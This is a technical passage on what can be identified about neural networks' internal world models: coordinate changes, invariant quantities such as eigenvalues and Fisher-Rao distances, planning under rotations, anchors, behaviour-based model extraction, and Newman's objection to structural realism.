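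If A multiplies a vector v by λ, then GAG⁻¹(Gv) = GAv = λGv, so A and GAG⁻¹ have the same eigenvalues. If G is a rotation Q, then GAG⁻¹ = QAQᵀ, as in the theorem on controlled world models. Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proves that if F is the best linear predictor of a model's next hidden state, then GFG⁻¹ is the best one after the change of coordinates.

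For the circling lamp, the rule is (x, y) → (−y, x) in network C and (x, y) → (−2y, x/2) in network A. Both rules have eigenvalues i and −i. Each eigenvalue raised to the fourth power is 1, so we can tell from either network that the lamp returns to its starting point after four steps.

Eigenvalues don't tell us which variable is which. Suppose a room's temperature and humidity fluctuate around their averages, and that after an hour 90% of a temperature deviation remains but only 85% of a humidity deviation. A network that rotates the two variables by 45 degrees has the transition matrix

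[0.875  0.025]
[0.025  0.875]

The matrix has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.85, and its eigenvectors give the directions of the two variables. It doesn't determine which direction is temperature and which is humidity, because a different rotation would have produced the same matrix if humidity had faded more slowly. Someone who already knew that temperature fades more slowly could label both directions. If the two rates were equal, as they are in the Gaussian world of the LeJEPA recovery theorem, every direction would be an eigenvector, so the matrix wouldn't identify the variables' directions.

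The eigenvalues are also comparable only if both networks represent the same variables. Hong describes a language model that predicts the next token as well as possible, but part of its hidden state drifts at random and has no effect on the output. A rule fitted to the whole hidden state would have extra eigenvalues of 1 that correspond to nothing in the text.

| Quantity | Rotation or reflection | Invertible linear map | Any reversible map |
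|---|---|---|---|
| Distances and angles between inputs | Same | Changes | Changes |
| What a weighted sum can recover | Same | Same | Changes |
| Rank and parallelism | Same | Same | Changes |
| Eigenvalues of a linear transition | Same | Same | Can change |
| Number of steps before a cycle repeats | Same | Same | Same |
| The network's predictions, if later layers compensate | Same | Same | Same |
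| The direction that stands for temperature | Changes | Changes | May not exist |

### Distances between predictions

Since predictions don't depend on internal coordinates, we can also measure how far apart two inputs are by comparing the predictions they lead to. The *Fisher–Rao distance* between two probability distributions p and q is

2 arccos Σ √(p(y) q(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and π if they have no possible answer in common. A theorem by Chentsov singles out the underlying measure of length as the only one, up to scale, that is unaffected by changes that preserve statistical information. For example, splitting one answer into two by a coin toss doesn't change the distance.

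In the lamp example, networks A and C make the same predictions once their output vectors compensate for the stretch. In both networks, the predictions for east and west are 2.27 apart, and so are those for north and south. A's activations for the same pairs are 4 and 2 apart.

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) compared ten language models in this way. They included Transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, and ranged from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Picozzi gave every model the same passages and tabulated the distances between each model's next-token distributions. The average rank correlation between two models' tables was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between activations in the middle layers and 0.61 in the last layer. Because the models used four different tokenizers, Picozzi also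 converted every prediction into a distribution over the next byte of text. The agreement between models with different tokenizers was then 0.91.

The lower scores for activations don't show that the hidden layers have less in common, because a comparison that ignored linear maps might have given higher scores.

Agreement between predictions is also less surprising than agreement between hidden layers, because training rewards every model for matching the same text. For pairs of models with the same tokenizer, Picozzi calculated that the closeness of their predictions guaranteed a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.67. The observed correlation was 0.76 to 0.83. In another experiment, three types of network learned pairs of artificial languages. Switching to the other language in a pair changed the output distances almost exactly as the languages' known probabilities implied, while switching the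 type of network hardly changed them.

The shared geometry therefore seems to be mainly a property of the language, and an investigator could in principle estimate much of it from text without examining a network's internals. The shared geometry also leaves out anything in the hidden state that doesn't affect the next token.

The same approach can measure changes inside a network by their effect on its output. If we change the activations h by a small amount δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

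½ δᵀG(h)δ

where the matrix G(h) depends on the network and the input. Picozzi tested this formula in 99 settings across 11 models. The ratio of the actual to the predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.95 to 1.22. A change of coordinates alters δ and G in ways that cancel out. For example, moving the lamp's representation 0.2 to the east in network A has the same effect as moving it 0.1 in network C, so the two changes have the same length by this measure. An investigator can therefore compare how strongly predictions depend on different directions, but still won't know what the directions represent.

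### Planning in rotated coordinates

Klindt and colleagues prove that an unknown rotation makes no difference for some planning problems. Suppose a network represents the state z as Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q, and each step of a plan has a cost ℓ(z, a) for taking action a in state z. If rotating the state never changes the cost, so that ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) for every orthogonal R, then the best plan in the network's coordinates is also the best plan in the world, with the same expected cost.

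To prove this, note that if a sequence of actions takes the world through states z₁, z₂, …, the representation passes through Qz₁, Qz₂, …. Each step has the same cost in both coordinate systems, so each plan's total cost is also the same in both, and so is the lowest-cost plan. The theorem assumes that the planner has the correct transition rule in the network's coordinates, which it would have to learn separately.

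The most useful case is reaching a goal, where we minimize the squared distance between the final state and a target z\*. The target has to rotate along with the state. This happens automatically if we specify the target with a photograph and encode it with the same network, so we never need to know its true coordinates.

A stretch can change which plan ranks first. Suppose the goal is to move the lamp to the centre of the room, but the only available plans leave it 1 metre to the east or 1.5 metres to the north. In network C, which has the true positions, the squared distances are 1 and 2.25, so the first plan is better. In network A they are 4 and 2.25, so the second plan looks better. A plan that reached the centre exactly would rank first in both networks.

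Klindt and colleagues tested planning with their encoders for the simulated robot arm. They drew a straight line in each encoder's representation from a starting image to a goal image and divided it into 15 steps. They then replaced each point with whichever of 10,000 held-out images had the closest representation, and compared the length of the resulting path in joint angles with the length of the direct path. Over 30 pairs of images, the encoder trained on Gaussian joint angles did about as well as an oracle that used the true angles. The encoders trained on a policy's movements produced longer, curved paths.

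However, this experiment doesn't test the rotation part of the theorem, because any invertible linear map keeps straight lines straight. An encoder that stretched one joint angle would have done almost as well. The experiment also involved no actions or dynamics. The result is good evidence that an approximately linear representation helps with interpolation, but it gives little evidence about whether costs carry over.

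The theorem doesn't apply when only one variable matters. Suppose an engineer wants to keep the temperature T close to its average and doesn't care about the humidity H, with both measured in standard deviations. The true cost is T². If the network has rotated the variables by 45 degrees, its coordinates are

y₁ = (T − H)/√2 and y₂ = (T + H)/√2

If an engineer takes y₁ for temperature and penalises y₁², the controller will let the room get much too hot as long as it is equally too humid. The correct cost is (y₁ + y₂)²/2, but the engineer can't write it down without knowing which direction represents temperature. Klindt and colleagues include quadratic costs with weights chosen in the network's coordinates among the applications of their theorem, though they note that these weights correspond to different ones for the true variables. A planner using them still solves a well-defined problem,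 but it may not be the one the engineer intended.

### How many anchors fix the coordinates?

To find the direction for temperature, we need *anchors*, which are inputs or directions whose real-world meaning or counterpart in another network we know independently. How many we need depends on the residual freedom, which is the set of transformations still possible after we apply every other constraint. For a layer with 4,096 neurons and 4,096 latent variables, the residual freedom is as follows.

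| Class | Residual freedom | Anchors needed, without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutation | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ · 4,096! possibilities | 1, if its values are nonzero and all differ in size |
| Orthogonal | 8,386,560 parameters | 4,095, which leave one reflection open |
| Invertible linear | 16,777,216 parameters | 4,096 |

Each anchor here is an input for which we know all the latent variables. To see why d anchors fix a linear map in d dimensions, make their latent vectors the columns of a matrix Z and their activations the columns of a matrix Y. Then Y = GZ, and if the latent vectors are linearly independent, Z has an inverse and

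G = YZ⁻¹

With fewer anchors, G's effect on at least one direction is undetermined. If the map may also include a constant shift, one more anchor is needed.

For a rotation, the first anchor fixes 4,095 parameters, since we already know the length of its image and learn only its direction. The second fixes 4,094, because we also know the angle between its image and the first anchor's image, and so on down to 1, for a total of 8,386,560. If the measured lengths and angles don't match the ones we knew in advance, the map isn't a rotation.

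An investigator who cares only about temperature needs much less information per anchor. 4,096 inputs with known temperatures determine the weights w for which w · y equals the temperature. If w must lie in a known 50-dimensional subspace, 50 inputs are enough.

Noise raises these numbers considerably. Suppose the anchors are random Gaussian samples, each neuron's activation includes independent noise of variance σ², and we estimate G from n anchors by least squares. When we use the estimate to predict the activations for a new input, the error in G adds an average squared error per neuron of

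σ² · d/(n − d − 1)

With 4,098 anchors, the error added by estimation is 4,096 times the noise. It equals the noise at 8,193 anchors and falls to a tenth of it at about 45,000. A rotation has half as many parameters, so with many anchors its estimate adds about half as much error.

More anchors don't help with systematic errors. A thermometer next to a radiator gives misleading labels however many readings we take. If every labelled photograph shows the lamp beside a chair, we can't use the labels to tell the lamp's direction from the chair's.

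Labels are the most obvious source of anchors, but interventions can be more informative. Suppose the representation is linear in the lamp's position. If we move the lamp one metre east and change nothing else, the difference between the representations before and after is the direction that stands for "east". The other variables cancel out, so we don't need to know their values. One such experiment for each latent variable determines the whole map. Outside a simulator, though, it is hard to change one thing without changing anything else.

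Inputs that both networks have processed are usually the easiest anchors to obtain. We can use them to carry labels over from one network to the other, but not to find out what any direction means.

### Reading the model from behaviour

Studying what an agent does, instead of its activations, also avoids internal coordinates. *General agents contain world models* applies this approach to an environment with finitely many states, where each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. For every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

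To find the probability P that action a leads from state s to state s′, we offer the agent a series of bets. In each bet, the agent uses its first action to signal whether it will aim for at most k successes in the next N attempts or more than k. An attempt consists of taking action a in state s, and it succeeds if it leads to s′. A competent agent chooses whichever option is more likely.

For example, suppose a robot's push moves the lamp from the centre to the east wall with probability 0.7. In ten attempts, the chance of at most six successes is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The robot therefore bets on "more than k" up to k = 6 and on "at most k" from k = 7, and the switch at 7 out of 10 reveals the probability. The error in the estimate of P is at most

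√(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error was low and shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. The paper also proves that longer goals are essential, because the policy of an agent that optimises only the immediate result of its next action can reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

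Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments they can only partly observe, and also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough.

This method produces a table of probabilities, which needs no rotation or alignment. But every question refers to states such as "lamp at the east wall", and the agent must already connect these names with the right situations. The list of states therefore provides a complete set of anchors in advance. An investigator studying an unfamiliar network that receives only pixels would first have to decide what the states are, and then find a way to ask about them.

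The theorem assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the method also recovers the environment's probabilities, which may differ from the agent's beliefs. If we instead assume that the agent's choices would succeed in its own model, the same procedure recovers that model.

If an agent isn't competent, its behaviour may not determine a model at all. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that if an agent is less than optimal and chooses its actions based only on the current state and the goal, there is always some long enough goal at which it does arbitrarily badly compared with the best possible agent. They therefore test one transition at a time. When an agent passes the test for a transition, the estimate of P is off by at most

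1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.007, compared with 0.065 for the earlier one. But the test requires checking the agent's answers against the true probability, or a good estimate of it. So it can certify what an agent knows about a known environment, but can't be used to learn about an unknown one.

Lu and colleagues also prove a negative result about goals at which the agent does badly. Suppose its success rate on each of these goals falls short of the best possible rate by more than a fraction γ. Then, for any δ smaller than γ, there is a false model of the environment in which the same behaviour would come within δ of the best. For example, a robot that always takes the long way round a table behaves sensibly in a model where the short way is blocked. We can't tell from its behaviour whether it believes the short way is blocked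 or is bad at planning. The guaranteed error in the false model can be small. With γ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, goals of ten steps and a best success rate of 100%, at least one transition probability is wrong by more than 0.02.

In a maze with 625 states, the researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reached the key and the door by nearly optimal routes, but often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. A model extracted from behaviour may therefore be reliable for some transitions and meaningless for others.

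### Newman's objection

Without labels, interventions or named states, we can know only the structure of a network's world model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, Bertrand Russell and Rudolf Carnap took a similar position about science in the 1920s, arguing that it tells us only about purely logical features of the world. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman objected that such knowledge would be nearly empty.

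Suppose we learn only that some relation among four objects has the structure of a square, in which each object is related to two others. We have learned only that there are four objects, because we can assign any four objects to the corners of a square and define two as related if their corners are adjacent. In the same way, any network with enough distinct states has some relation among its states that mirrors the room. Sutter and colleagues' theorem that unrestricted alignment maps can find any algorithm that solves the task relies on a similar freedom.

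The usual reply to Newman's objection is to specify the relation. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023), which compares language models' representations of words with brain scans, points out that the objection applies only if we claim merely that some relation exists. The study compares the same relation in both systems, a remedy Newman had proposed. Distances between activations are specific in this sense, because we can calculate them without first looking at the world. But we also have to specify a relation in the world, such as distance in metres, which takes knowledge from outside the network.

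Others restrict which relations count. *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (Yudell) discusses a proposal to add phrases such as "it is physically necessary that" to structural claims. For a network, this could mean requiring the relation to hold when we intervene on the activations, which most arbitrary relations would fail to do. *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument* (Smithson, 2017) mentions a common complaint that such replies abandon the spirit of structural realism, and recommends returning to one of the original reasons for the view. This is the no miracles argument, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least approximately true. A relation invented after the fact doesn't explain any successes, including a network's success at predicting new cases.

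If we keep only a representation's structure, we can extract little from it. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) argues that a purely structural view of theories hardly differs from constructive empiricism, the view that we should believe only what a theory implies about things we can observe. By the same argument, the claim that a network contains a world model would mean little more than that it predicts well.

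*Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two versions of the structural view. In the first, we know only that some relations or other satisfy a theory, and Newman is right that we then know only how many things there are. In the second, we know the structure of particular relations, which is far from trivial, though we still don't know which objects stand in them. A network's invariant quantities give us the second kind of knowledge. In the room with the two fluctuating variables, we would know that one deviation shrinks by 10% an hour and the other by 15%, which isn't true of most rooms, but we would need a thermometer to find out which variable is temperature.
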